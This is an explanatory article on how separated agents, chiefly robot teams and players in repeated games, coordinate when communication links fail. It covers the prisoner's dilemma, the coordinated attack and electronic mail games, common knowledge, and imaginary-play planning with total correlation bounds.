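# Coordination Between Separated Agents Through Occasional Contact, and What It Implies for AI Systems

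## Separated agents, lost messages and repeated games

Coordination under intermittent contact is the problem of how separated agents can keep working together when they can exchange messages only some of the time. The agents may be robots, computer programs, companies or people. Roboticists and designers of distributed computer systems have studied the problem mostly for agents that want the same thing, while game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have studied it mostly for agents whose goals differ.

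Suppose two survey robots are mapping a rocky valley and talk over a radio that needs a clear line of sight. In the morning they agree that one will map the north slope and the other the south. Around noon the northern robot drives behind a ridge and loses the link. An hour later it reaches a cliff that neither robot's map showed, so it turns round and starts on a gully to the south, but it cannot tell its partner. By evening both robots may have surveyed that gully and left half the north slope unmapped, although both were carrying out the same instruction.

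The robots could instead belong to two mining companies that have agreed that each robot will spend the afternoon's battery charting hazards for both. Behind the ridge, either robot could prospect for its own company and still navigate by the other's chart. The terrain and the dead link are the same as before, but a message about a cliff would not help much, because each robot can profit from conduct that the other cannot see.

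Isolation, or a gap, is a period in which separated agents exchange no messages and cannot see each other's actions.

### Two kinds of problem

Robots with one owner face a shared-goal problem, in which all agents want the same outcome and can fail only by acting on different information or plans. The mining companies' robots face a mixed-motive problem, in which cooperation benefits all but each agent can gain by defecting (dropping its own part while the others keep up theirs). Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the same distinction for AI agents and call the two failures miscoordination and conflict. They count a goal as shared only if the agents have identical preferences over outcomes, so two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not qualify. They add that unequal information can lead to either failure, so a dead link alone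 does not show which problem the agents have.

Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

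Robots exploring as a team commonly survey the same ground twice. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) measured the effort needed to avoid this, using simulated teams of three robots with line-of-sight radio on four maps. Each run ended when all three robots knew at least 99 percent of the open ground. Between contacts, each robot worked from the last time-stamped plan it had received from each teammate. Some teams met at fixed rendezvous, and others shared maps only when their robots happened to meet. A third group had scheduled contact windows, but a robot went to meet a teammate only if the detour was small after accounting for the new ground it could cover on the way. After many missed windows, a meeting became compulsory.

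The flexible schedule was fastest on average on every map, by up to 23 percent. Teams with fixed rendezvous had the most knowledge in common for much of a run, but they had covered less ground in total because the robots kept driving back to meet. Compared with chance encounters, the flexible schedule saved only 1.9 percent in a tunnel network with a few busy junctions, where robots tended to cross paths anyway, and 10.3 percent once the researchers added more connecting tunnels. More contact is not always better, even among agents with one goal, because a meeting requires travel and its value depends on how likely the robots are to duplicate each other's work. Real robots would get less out of each meeting than the simulated ones, which always knew exactly where they were and mapped without error, making it trivial to merge two maps.

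In *MEF-Explore* (2025), exploration took longer and succeeded less often when the researchers switched off all communication between robots. According to *Connectivity-Aware Graph Extension for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026), most papers on robot exploration assume continuous and reliable updates, and only a quarter of the studies it cites deal with unreliable links and fully distributed teams.

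NASA's CADRE mission will test a shared-goal team on the Moon, where three small rovers will map a patch of ground for roughly two weeks. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes how the rovers will elect a leader, divide the tasks and redraw the plan when one of them runs low on charge. Kanjumba gave late 2026 as the launch date for IM-3, the lander mission that carries them, but *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (Jspace News, 2026) gives early 2027.

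### How a link fails

The mildest fault is a fixed delay, where every message arrives equally late. A radio signal, for example, takes about 1.3 seconds to cross the 384,000 kilometres between the Earth and the Moon. The receiver knows exactly how old each message is and can allow for it. With a random delay, the receiver loses that certainty, and messages can arrive in the wrong order. Time stamps fix the ordering, but a robot that has heard nothing for ten minutes still cannot tell whether its partner is idle or the link is slow.

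When the link can drop messages, a robot that sends a plan cannot tell whether its partner received it. Receipts can also be lost, so no number of them gives the two robots common knowledge of the plan. Common knowledge means that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

During a blackout, no messages get through. If two robots both know that it will end at four o'clock, when the northern one clears the ridge, they can plan around it. More often, they know that it will end but not when. A blackout may also never end, because the partner may have fallen into a ravine, so a robot needs a rule for when to stop waiting. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) deals with robot teams split into groups by a closing door or a new obstacle, in one case into three groups with no contact between them. No central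 planner can reach all the groups, so the robots need a recovery procedure that they can run without one.

The last two cases also differ for agents with conflicting interests, because an agent that cheats will eventually have to face its partner if the blackout ends, but may never have to if the blackout is permanent.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The mining companies' afternoon has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect on a cooperator, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the "sucker" payoff for being exploited.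 Common values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used. For the robots they give this table, with A's payoff first:

| | B charts hazards (cooperates) | B prospects (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A charts hazards (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A prospects (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B charts, A gets 5 by prospecting and 3 by charting. If B prospects, A gets 1 by prospecting and 0 by charting. A gets more by prospecting in both cases, and so does B, so both prospect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both charted. This mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each per round, which is still less than the 3 from cooperating.

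A radio call beforehand does not change this. Such a call is cheap talk, meaning messages that do not bind anyone or affect payoffs. An agent that promises to chart hazards still faces the same payoffs in the table, and Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, note that talk before a single prisoner's dilemma has no effect on the equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues observe that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie. Announcing "I will take the north slope" is therefore enough to coordinate robots with one owner, but it is useless between competitors who will never meet again.

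### Playing again

A repeated game is the same game played many times by the same players, so that later play can respond to earlier play. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is almost the same. Under this second interpretation, a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average.

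Two strategies come up constantly. Grim trigger cooperates until it observes a defection, then always defects. The mathematician John Nash described it in written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, and the entrants in the second knew the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined. In a close replication about twenty years later, it came fourteenth of fifty.

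Suppose that both robots play grim trigger and that each sees the other's move before the next round. A robot that always cooperates earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1−δ). A robot that defects now earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which sums to 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation holds when

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5,

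or in general δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). At δ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.4 cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.67, so the agreement collapses. The threat behind it is believable, because once both robots are defecting neither gains by going back to cooperation alone.

With a milder punishment, players must be more patient for cooperation to last. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1−δ²). Steady cooperation does at least as well only if δ is at least 2/3.

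A known last round also removes the reason to cooperate. If both companies know that the survey will last exactly thirty afternoons, the thirtieth is a single prisoner's dilemma and both robots defect. Nothing done on the twenty-ninth can change that, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people seldom play this way except in the last few rounds, which suggests that the argument assumes players are more certain of each other's rationality than real players are.

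When a repeated game has no known last round, the folk theorem, a family of results, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes as equilibria. These include cooperation, but also defection in every round. A δ above 0.5 therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the players still need a way to settle on it.

The figure of 0.5 also depends on each robot seeing a defection before the next round begins. If a defection stays hidden for several rounds, the defector collects the temptation payoff several times before punishment starts, so cooperation needs a higher δ. Response speed affects human cooperation too. In laboratory experiments reported in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea found that pairs who could see and answer each other's moves at any moment cooperated more than twice as much as pairs who could do so only eight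 times a minute.

### Losing speech and losing sight

Suppose a ridge cuts off radio contact between two robots, but each robot's camera can still pick out the other's wheel tracks on the far slope. Grim trigger works as before, since it needs no messages. Robots with a shared goal lose more, because tracks show where a partner has been but not where it will go next.

Or suppose a relay satellite carries only text. Two robots with the same owner lose little, since neither has a reason to send a false report. Between the mining companies, a report such as "charted hazards all afternoon" is cheap talk, because nobody can check it.

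Monitoring is what players learn about each other's actions, and it comes in three kinds. With perfect monitoring, every player sees every move. With noisy public monitoring, all players see the same imperfect signal, such as a blurred satellite image sent to both companies. With noisy private monitoring, each player has an imperfect signal of its own and does not know what the others have seen. For example, a robot might judge its partner's chart by how often its own wheels sink where the chart shows firm ground. The classic economic case is secret price-cutting, where a firm sees only its own sales and has to guess whether a bad month was caused by a rival's cheating or by weak demand.

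Whether communication helps players depends on the kind of monitoring. Awaya and Krishna report that, for any fixed discount factor, communication does not change the set of equilibrium payoffs under perfect monitoring or noisy public monitoring, provided that players who cannot talk can watch a public random event, such as a coin toss. They prove that under noisy private monitoring, some games with a high but fixed discount factor have an equilibrium with communication that does better than every equilibrium without it. This works when the players' signals match closely as long as everyone cooperates and less closely otherwise, so that the players can check their reports against each other.

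The economist Takuo Sugaya had proved a folk theorem for very general private monitoring without communication. The two results are compatible because Sugaya's theorem covers the limit as players become ever more patient, while Awaya and Krishna hold δ fixed. Agents with a limited horizon are closer to the second case. Neither result determines which equilibrium players will reach. Even under perfect monitoring, talk may still help them find the good one.

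Noise can also lead a robot to punish a defection that never took place. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make mistakes, a single slip starts a long run of alternating defections. With any error rate between zero and one half, their average payoff in a long game tends to (3+1+0+5)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Grim trigger does worse, because one misread wheel track ends cooperation for good. One remedy is to forgive some defections. The political scientist Per Molander's formula for the highest rate of forgiveness that does not invite exploitation is min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)}, which for these payoffs is one defection in three. (The Stanford entry prints 25 percent, but its own formula gives a third.) Another remedy is for the players to talk about what happened, if each has some reason to believe the other.

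Contact therefore serves at least four purposes: agreeing on a plan, updating information, detecting defection and repairing misunderstandings. These may need different channels and schedules. One exchange before the robots separate might settle a plan for the whole day, but how quickly a map goes out of date depends on how often the terrain differs from what they expected. Agents have to check on a competitor before it can gain more from undetected defection than it would lose from punishment. Each purpose requires its own estimate of how often the agents need contact and what happens to them if it comes too late.

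## Why unreliable messages cannot make a joint plan certain

Two robots that agreed on a plan before they separated may need to change it later over a link that drops messages. If they must act together or not at all, no number of messages will make them certain that both will act.

### The coordinated attack

The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, also known as the two generals problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version in which two divisions of an army camp on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. A messenger takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost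 or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time.

General A sends "attack at dawn" to General B, who receives it. A does not know that the message arrived, and will not attack until B confirms. B confirms, but cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. So A has to confirm receiving the confirmation, and B then has to confirm receiving A's reply.

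No number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack, and the proof is by induction on that number. If the messenger delivers none, general B has not heard of any attack, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose that k messages are never enough but that some plan works with k+1. The general who sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the two attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message goes missing. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

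The only plans that never send a general out alone are therefore those under which neither general attacks. Halpern and Moses prove that even if the generals may attack at different times, no plan can guarantee that the second will eventually attack once the first has.

Extra confirmations barely reduce the risk that one general attacks alone. Suppose each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, and the plan requires n deliveries in a row. The sender of the nth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so one general attacks alone if the first n−1 messages arrive and the nth does not. This has probability 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.01. With n = 1, that is 1 percent, and the generals attack together 99 percent of the time. With n = 10, the risk of a lone attack is still 0.91 percent, while the chance of a joint attack falls to 90.4 percent.

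### Common knowledge and uncertain timing

A fact φ is common knowledge when everyone knows φ (Eφ), everyone knows that everyone knows φ (E²φ), and so on without end. Each message that reaches a general adds at most one level to this series. A plan that guarantees a joint attack requires every level, because a general who attacks under such a plan knows that the other is attacking, knows that the other knows this too, and so on without limit.

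Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without them. The same holds if every message is sure to arrive but may take any length of time.

Even a tiny uncertainty about timing can keep two machines from being fully sure of what the other knows. In one example, a machine called R2 sends an undated message to another called D2, and both know that it arrives either at once or after exactly d seconds. R2 must wait d seconds after sending to be sure that D2 has it. D2 cannot tell which delay occurred, so when the message arrives, it has to allow that R2 has only just sent it and will need another d seconds to be sure. R2, in turn, has to allow that D2 received the message late, so it must wait until 2d seconds after sending to know that D2 knows that R2 knows the message arrived.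 Each further level of knowledge about the other's knowledge takes another d seconds, and since there is no last level, the machines never reach them all.

Delay alone does not prevent common knowledge. If the message always took exactly d seconds, its sending would become common knowledge after d seconds. A shared clock also solves the problem, because R2 can write the sending time into the message, and d seconds later both machines know that it has arrived and that the other knows.

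Real clocks never agree perfectly, though, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain new common knowledge. People cannot either, because two listeners never take in an announcement at exactly the same instant. People and computers still coordinate, which suggests that most joint action requires something weaker than common knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

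Generals who insist on certainty are unusual, and one might expect that players content with good odds would attack after enough confirmations. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that they may not. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, gives a version with simple numbers. The enemy is strong or weak with equal probability, and only general A learns which. If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message goes missing, which happens to each with probability ε. Each general then sees only how many messages his own computer sent, and decides. Against a weak enemy the payoffs are these, with A's first:

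| | B attacks | B stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **A stays put** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Against a strong enemy, a general who attacks gets −2 whatever the other does, and one who stays put gets 0. If it were common knowledge that the enemy was weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

Suppose A's computer has sent a message and no reply has come. Either A's message went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1−ε)ε. The chance that A's own message is the missing one is therefore

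ε / (ε + (1−ε)ε) = 1/(2−ε),

which is always more than half. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.5025. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other general attacks with a probability q for which q − 2(1−q) ≥ 0, or q ≥ 2/3.

If B has received no message, the enemy is strong with probability 1/(1+ε), about 0.99, so B stays put. If A has sent one message and had no reply, there is a 0.5025 probability that B received nothing and will stay put. Even if B would attack after receiving the message, A's expected payoff from attacking is 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51, so A stays put too. If B has received one message and nothing since, B's confirmation was probably lost. That would leave A in the position just described, so B stays put. The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages, so neither general attacks, however many get through.

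Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic. It also extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, as a robot team might.

The result depends on the payoffs. A general who stays put loses nothing when the other attacks alone and is defeated, so the two do not strictly share a goal. Suppose instead that both care about the army's total payoff, which is 2 for a joint attack, −2 for a lone one and 0 for none, and that B attacks on receiving any message. If A has sent one message and heard nothing, A expects about −0.01 from attacking and about −1 from staying put, because B may already be attacking. A therefore attacks, and the chain of reasoning fails at that step. Never attacking is still an equilibrium, so the generals must have agreed on the better rule beforehand, but robots with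 one owner can have such a rule built in.

### How people play it

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real players would follow the argument to its end, and at first they do not. Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people playing a variant of the game attacked together once they had received a certain number of messages. Over several repetitions they required more messages, until they could no longer coordinate.

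Strzalecki explains the early success by proposing that people reason through only a limited number of steps. If players mostly believe that their partners reason through fewer steps than they do, all of them can attack after some finite number of messages. The later failure fits the standard theory better and suggests that practice can make coordination worse when each player learns to demand one more confirmation than before.

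Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, made messages voluntary and costly, and found several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages, and in another, a single message is enough to coordinate. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested such changes in the laboratory. They found little evidence that the changes made people heed the messages, and some results contradicted the prediction.

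### Settling for high probability

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has occurred, and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event occurs. When p = 1, common p-belief is essentially common knowledge.

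Suppose the generals switch off the automatic confirmations, so that A sends one message with a 1 percent chance of loss and B does not reply. If the message arrives, B is certain that it did, A gives its arrival a probability of 0.99, and both know that the enemy is weak. The weakness is therefore common 0.99-belief, well above the 2/3 that the payoffs require, so both can attack. With the confirmations on, every event the generals could rely on has a boundary, a message count at which one general thinks it more likely than not that the other's count is just outside it. Common p-belief then fails for every p above one half, however many messages arrive. Coordination depends on how confident each agent is when it is supposed to act, and further confirmations create new points of doubt.

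A sender can raise that confidence by repeating the message. If a link loses one message in ten and the losses are independent, three copies will all be lost only once in a thousand times. During a blackout, the losses are not independent, and all three copies are lost together. A mediator can also inform both players in the same way, so that neither depends on the other for the news. According to *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, this allows the players to coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs.

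### Dates on messages

When delays vary, the recipient also needs to know how old a message is. Steiner and Stewart (2011), in *Communication, timing, and common learning*, found that undated messages can prevent players from ever approaching common knowledge, and that dated messages prevent this only under narrower conditions.

In one example, B knows a fact from the start, and A discovers it at a random time. If they never communicate, the fact still comes close to common knowledge, because after long enough B can be confident that A has found out, and A can be confident that B thinks so. Now suppose A sends one undated message on finding out, and it always arrives, after one period or two with equal probability. For some p below 1, the fact then never becomes common p-belief. If the message took one period, A has to allow an even chance that it took two. If it took two, B has to allow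 that it took one, and so that A found out a period later than A really did. These doubts build on each other, each placing A's discovery or the message's arrival later, until they reach the possibility that A has not found out yet.

Steiner and Stewart show that this happens whenever messages are undated and fast, meaning that after a long silence B still sees a real chance that A has not found out. A link that sometimes loses messages does not cause this problem, because B eventually concludes that a message was lost. This holds only if B has its own source for the fact. If B can learn it only from A, undated messages with random delays fail even when a fixed number of them always arrive.

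If messages are dated, any finite exchange in which every message eventually arrives brings the players close to common knowledge, because the recipient can work out how confident the sender must be by now. This can still fail if the players exchange confirmations endlessly and very long delays are common enough that a sender who has waited a long time for a reply still doubts that the last message arrived.

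### Which tasks need certainty

Halpern and Moses define several weaker forms of common knowledge, each suited to a looser kind of joint action:

| Form | What agents have | What the link must provide | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | All know at the same instant | An exact delay, or a shared clock and a maximum delay | Exactly simultaneous action |
| Common knowledge within a window | All come to know within a fixed time of each other | Sure delivery, with arrival times close together | Actions a few moments apart |
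| Time-stamped common knowledge | Each knows when its own clock reads T | A maximum delay and a maximum clock error | Work in numbered phases |
| Eventual common knowledge | All come to know sooner or later | Sure delivery, however late | Updates that each agent applies on arrival |

Distributed databases work without exact simultaneity. Their sites record the same transaction at slightly different times, so their records briefly disagree. This matters only if a site has to act on the records before they match.

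When news can travel only by message, a link that can lose every message provides none of the four. How much that matters depends on the harm done when one agent acts alone. If acting together gains G and acting alone loses L, an agent should act when it thinks the probability that its partner will act is at least L/(G+L). Two robots lowering a fragile instrument, with G = 1 and L = 99, each need to be at least 99 percent confident that the other will act. A surveyor that announces a move to a new gully risks only some duplicated mapping if the message is lost. With G = 1 and L = 0.1, it needs only about 9 percent confidence, so it may do well to move whether or not its partner has heard.

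Agents can also avoid the problem by agreeing on a plan before they separate. The generals are stuck partly because they start without one. If they had agreed while still in one camp to attack at dawn, they would have needed only their clocks to coordinate. Robots that must carry out a plan during a communications blackout can do the same. But the plan is then hard to change. A general who sees enemy reinforcements has to send the cancellation across the same valley, and cannot be sure that it arrived.

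Agents can agree in advance to treat silence as a signal to cancel. Halpern and Moses describe two machines with synchronised clocks that each send "OK" at every tick as long as every earlier "OK" from the other has arrived on time. If one goes missing, the machine that expected it stops sending, and the other machine notices one tick later. Two robots carrying a beam could start at an agreed time, keep going while the signals arrive, and set the beam down within a tick of each other if the link fails.

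## Acting on a model of the absent partner

Two robots carrying a beam can reasonably stop whenever they lose each other's signal, but a survey team that did so would map very little. Agents with a shared goal and a joint plan can often keep working because each knows the plan the others are following. A robot that last heard from its partner ten minutes ago can estimate its partner's current position and act on that estimate until the link returns.

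### Imaginary play

*Planning Not to Talk* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm called imaginary play. The agents move in steps, and each sees only its own state, such as its square on a grid. Given the states of all the agents, the joint plan assigns a probability to each joint action, which is one action per agent. The team succeeds if it reaches a target without first entering a forbidden state, such as two robots standing too close together.

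While the link works, the agents tell each other their states at every step, draw one joint action from the plan together, and each carry out their own part. When it fails, each agent does the following alone:

1. It takes each teammate's last known state and last agreed action, and draws the teammate's present state at random from a model of how that teammate moves.
2. It draws a joint action from the plan, using its own real state and the imagined states of the others.
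3. It carries out its own part of that joint action.
4. It uses the other parts to move its imagined teammates on by one step, then goes back to step 2.

When contact returns, the agents exchange their real states, replace the imagined ones and go back to drawing joint actions together. They report only their current states, so they have no conflicting records to merge.

The simulation can go wrong even if the model is right. Suppose the plan sends robot 2 through a narrow valley before robot 1. If robot 2 slips twice on the way, robot 1's simulated copy of it will probably have left the valley while the real one is still inside, and robot 1 will drive in. How often such errors matter depends on how closely the plan ties one robot's actions to the other's position.

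### Total correlation

Karabag and colleagues measure that dependence with total correlation, which they build from entropy. The entropy H of a random outcome is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible results. It is zero for a certain outcome and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin toss. Let Xⁱ be the path of agent i, meaning its whole sequence of states and actions, and let X be the paths of all N agents taken together, both under full contact. The total correlation of the plan is

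C = H(X¹) + … + H(Xᴺ) − H(X).

If the paths are independent, the separate entropies add up to the joint entropy and C is zero. C grows when one agent's actions depend on another's state, or when the plan includes a random choice that the agents have to make together.

C also equals the divergence between the team's behaviour with full contact and its behaviour with none. An agent that imagines its teammates from the start draws a complete story of the team from the joint plan and acts out its own part. Its own path therefore has the same probabilities as under full contact. But each agent draws a different story, so the paths are now independent of one another. If P(x) is the probability of the joint path x with full contact, its probability without contact is the product P₁(x₁) × … × P_N(x_N). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is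 from another, is then

Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / (P₁(x₁) × … × P_N(x_N))].

Splitting the logarithm gives −H(X) from the numerator and the sum of the separate entropies from the denominator, which add up to C. This is also why the agents draw their teammates' states at random instead of assuming the most likely one. Otherwise, the probabilities of an agent's own path could differ from those under full contact.

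For example, suppose two robots must take different valleys, and they plan to toss a coin to decide who goes where. On heads, robot 1 takes the upper valley and robot 2 takes the lower, and on tails they swap. Each robot's path has entropy ln 2, and so does the pair of paths, so C = ln 2. Without contact, each robot tosses its own coin, and half the time they end up in the same valley. If they had agreed before leaving that robot 1 would always take the upper valley and robot 2 the lower, C would be zero and they would lose nothing by being out of contact.

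They could also agree on the coin tosses in advance. In *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, a 2019 paper on software agents that jointly defend a computer network, all agents use a common random number generator, so they draw the same samples without exchanging messages. A shared list of random numbers would solve the two-valley coin-toss problem, but it would not tell robot 1 that robot 2 has slipped, because the slip is a physical event that the plan doesn't determine.

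*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) deals with agents that learn to find paths together by imitating an expert planner. Even if each agent learns its own share of the expert's behaviour perfectly, the team will not reproduce the expert's joint behaviour if the expert's choices for different agents depend on each other and the agents pick their actions by separate random draws. Messages about the surroundings can supply missing information, but they do not solve this problem while the final draws remain separate. Agents may therefore need to use contact to agree on what to do, as well as to report their positions.

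### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose that each step has a probability q of passing without contact, independently of the other steps, and that the team would succeed with probability v under full contact. Karabag and colleagues prove that with imaginary play its probability of success is at least

v − √(1 − exp(−qC)).

For v = 0.95 and C = 0.2, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives qC = 0.02. The square root is about 0.14, which leaves a guaranteed success rate of 0.81. With no contact, q = 1, so the square root is about 0.43 and the guarantee falls to 0.52. The table gives the guarantee for plans with weaker and stronger dependence, all with v = 0.95.

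| Share of steps without contact (q) | C = 0.05 | C = 0.2 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The guarantee depends only on the product of the dropout rate, q, and the dependence in the plan, C, so halving either improves it equally. Even small dropout rates weaken it considerably, because the guaranteed loss grows with the square root of qC. Keeping that loss within 0.1 requires qC to stay below about 0.01, so a plan with C = 0.2 needs contact in 95 percent of steps.

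These figures are lower bounds, and actual performance may be far better. In the coin-toss example, v is 1 and the formula guarantees a success probability of at least 0.29 without contact, but the robots succeed half the time. The bound is low because it covers the worst case, in which every change in the robots' joint behaviour turns a success into a failure. Most changes are harmless, since a distant partner's exact position seldom matters.

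A second lower bound helps when a plan depends heavily on contact but the link rarely fails. The team's chance of success is at least its chance of finishing before any message is lost, which is at least v(1−q)^(l/v), where l is the expected number of steps. For a plan with v = 0.99 and C = 13.8, a trip of ten steps, and a link that fails in 1 percent of them, the formula with C guarantees 0.63 and this one guarantees 0.89.

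The version with q assumes that losses are independent, which they are not in a blackout. For a blackout of any length or pattern that doesn't depend on what the robots do, the floor is v − √(1 − exp(−C)), the same as for no contact at all. This floor also holds if the link fails permanently at a moment that depends on where the robots have gone. Messages before the failure can only reduce the divergence between the team's behaviour and its behaviour under full contact.

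### Choosing a plan that needs less contact

C is a property of the plan, so designers can lower it before the agents set out. Karabag and colleagues test this on a map with two robots, two targets and two valleys. The lower valley is the shorter route for both robots and keeps them away from a lake, but it is so narrow that they have to communicate to take turns. The upper valley runs beside the lake, and if either robot falls in, the mission fails for both. If the robots take different valleys, they hardly need to know where the other is.

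The map is a five-by-five grid. A robot can move in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 5 percent chance of slipping, which takes the robot to a different neighbouring square. The researchers first computed a baseline plan that maximises success, assuming the link always works. They then computed a low-dependency plan that maximises the probability of success, minus 0.01 times the expected number of steps, minus 0.4 times an upper bound on C. They use an upper bound because the entropy of a single agent's path has no simple formula. Their method finds a local optimum, so a better plan may exist.

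The baseline sent both robots through the lower valley, and the other plan sent one through each. The results, with imaginary play during the gaps, were as follows:

| | Total correlation | Success with full contact | Success with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline plan | 13.8 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Low-dependency plan | 2.44 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Total correlation fell to about a fifth. One sentence in the paper gives the reduction as three orders of magnitude, but the abstract and plotted values both support a fifth. Without contact, the baseline lost 17 percentage points, which Karabag and colleagues round to twenty percent, while the low-dependency plan lost nothing measurable. The formula guarantees that plan a success rate of only about 0.01 without contact, but the team achieved 0.97. Total correlation was therefore useful for identifying which plan would survive a blackout, but it predicted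 that plan's success rate very poorly.

When the link works, the low-dependency plan succeeds two percentage points less often than the baseline. If the link either holds for the whole trip or is dead throughout, the low-dependency plan is still the better choice once the chance of a dead link exceeds about 12 percent, because the baseline's overall success rate (0.99 − 0.17 times that chance) then drops below 0.97. The baseline can tolerate much more lost contact if it comes in short gaps, with single steps dropping out at random. Its success rate began to fall significantly only when more than 40 percent of steps passed without contact, because each message that did arrive corrected both simulations before they had gone far wrong.

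In a harder test, three robots had to reach opposite corners of a small grid without colliding. Without contact, the baseline succeeded 17 percent of the time, while the low-dependency plan, which sent every robot anticlockwise around the edge, succeeded 70 percent of the time. Low-dependency plans also work when messages arrive but are unreliable. In *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning* (2023), agents on the two-valley map added random noise to their messages to keep their positions private, and the low-dependency plan performed 80 percent better than a baseline that ignored total correlation.

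Minimising total correlation is the wrong aim, however, when the team can count on some contact. Soudijani and Dimitrova (2025), in *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions*, study teams in which only a limited number of agents can talk at once. All agents know roughly where the others are, for instance which region of the map each is in, and use this to decide who gets to talk. The rest fall back on imaginary play. The researchers replace C with a penalty that counts only the dependence between agents who are out of contact when they need to communicate, and prove a bound of the same form. If no agents may talk, the penalty equals the total correlation.

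In one test, three robots cross an intersection, and only two may talk at a time. The plan with the lowest total correlation, 0.591, requires all three to coordinate at the second step, which the restriction forbids. Another plan has a higher total correlation, 0.693, but never requires more than two robots to coordinate at once, so it works perfectly under the restriction. A designer who compared plans only by total correlation would have rejected it.

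Sometimes robots can communicate less only if a lower chance of success is acceptable. In another test, robots had to pass through a crowded intersection, and their moves went astray 10 percent of the time. The best plan under full contact succeeded with probability 0.958, but no plan that good worked with only two robots talking. When Soudijani and Dimitrova accepted a probability of 0.92, they found a plan that needed only two robots to talk.

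### When the model is wrong

Imaginary play and its guarantee assume that the agents move independently, model each other correctly, and share a goal.

Independent movement means that one agent's action does not affect where another agent's action takes it. Two robots pushing a heavy box break this assumption. If robot 2 is stuck in a ditch, the box does not move, and robot 1 ends up somewhere it would not have been under full contact, whatever it imagines robot 2 is doing. Total correlation then no longer measures the effect of losing contact, and the bound does not apply. Robots that only need to avoid each other satisfy the assumption, because a collision in the model counts as a failed mission rather than a change in how they move.

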